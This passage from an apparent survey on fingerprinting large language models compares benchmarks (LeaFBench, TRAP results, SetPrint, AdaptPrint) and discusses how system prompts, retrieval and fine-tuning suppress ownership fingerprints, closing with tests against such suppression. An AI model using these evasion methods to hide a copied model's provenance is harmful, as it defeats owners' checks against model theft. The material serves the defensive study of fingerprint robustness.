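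LeaFBench leaves out fingerprints that owners train into a model, because Shao and colleagues class them as watermarks. The closest method to these that they tested is TRAP, which searches for a strange-looking suffix that makes one particular model give a chosen answer. They measure success by AUC, the probability that a true descendant scores higher than an unrelated model. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

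| Change to the suspect model | AUC for TRAP |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.757 |
| General-purpose system prompt | 0.728 |
| Role-playing system prompt | 0.762 |
| Step-by-step system prompt | 0.750 |
| Retrieved documents | 0.697 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.619 |

System prompts had little effect on TRAP, while retrieved documents and fine-tuning weakened it more. But TRAP performed poorly to begin with, so a system prompt could not reduce detection by much. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated models, TRAP identified only 23% of true descendants across the whole benchmark.

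LeaFBench also shows why accuracy is a poor measure for this task. If the seven model families are about equally large, a program that called every pair unrelated would be right at least 86% of the time, which is higher than TRAP's accuracy of 82%. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend looking at performance at low false positive rates.

*SetPrint* (2026), a November paper that uses LeaFBench, follows this advice and reports the share of descendants caught at a false positive rate of 1%. It also states its query budget of 200 replies per model, made up of ten replies to each of four questions and to four misspelled versions of each question. It reports the spread across five runs of the experiments. These details make methods easy to compare. An owner making accusations would need a much lower false positive rate, since 1% would produce about ten false alarms among 1,000 innocent services.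 *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the benchmark to models that also read images, with 154 versions.

AdaptPrint has the most realistic collection of system prompts, with 18 in total. Li and colleagues tested 12 target models under each prompt and always identified at least eight. Tests of trained fingerprints use fewer or simpler prompts, such as the four short ones in *The Shape of Ownership*.

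| | Prompts | Trained fingerprints | Unrelated models under changed prompts | Utility under each prompt | Prompts combined with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russinovich and colleagues | 7 short | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | 1 attack | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |
| Shao and colleagues | 3 kinds | No | Yes | Not reported | Reported separately |
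| Li and colleagues | 18, ten of them long | No | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |

The most obvious gap in existing tests is that they don't measure how useful the model remains under each system prompt. Without that measurement, nobody can tell which of the prompts that suppress the fingerprint a host would be willing to use. The benchmarks with good false positive controls also exclude secrets trained into the model, so an owner who wants to test one would have to combine LeaFBench's controls with AdaptPrint's prompts and add the fingerprint.

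### The four recommendations of Nasery and colleagues

Nasery and colleagues end their study of attacks with four recommendations for designers. Prompt tests can check some of them, but checking others requires access to token probabilities or a different kind of attack.

*Queries should look like ordinary user messages.* A screening instruction partly tests this by showing whether the model itself can recognise the queries. A separate filter may catch queries that the model misses, so the owner should also test them against a filter that blocks improbable text.

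*The response should not stand out in the model's token probabilities.* A fingerprint may pass every prompt test because the model is overconfident in the response, and this isn't visible in the reply's text. The model's owner can record the probabilities during the same runs and compare them with those for ordinary answers.

*Verification should not depend on the model repeating a memorised text exactly.* System prompts that change the style or language of the replies are a good test of this. If the saved replies contain reworded versions of the secret response that the matching rule missed, either the rule is too strict or the secret response is too long.

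*Fingerprints should be independent of one another, and nobody should be able to discover them by prompting the model.* To test independence, the owner can give the attacking team a few of the real pairs and ask it to write a system prompt that suppresses the rest. Instructional Fingerprinting should fail this test badly, because all its queries share one response. To test for discovery, the owner can generate thousands of replies without any secret query and search them for the secret responses. Russinovich and colleagues did this with Instructional Fingerprinting. The model produced its secret response three times in 10,000 outputs when started from an empty text, and more often when started from a single "#". A host that noticed the repeated sentence could block it without learning any of the queries.
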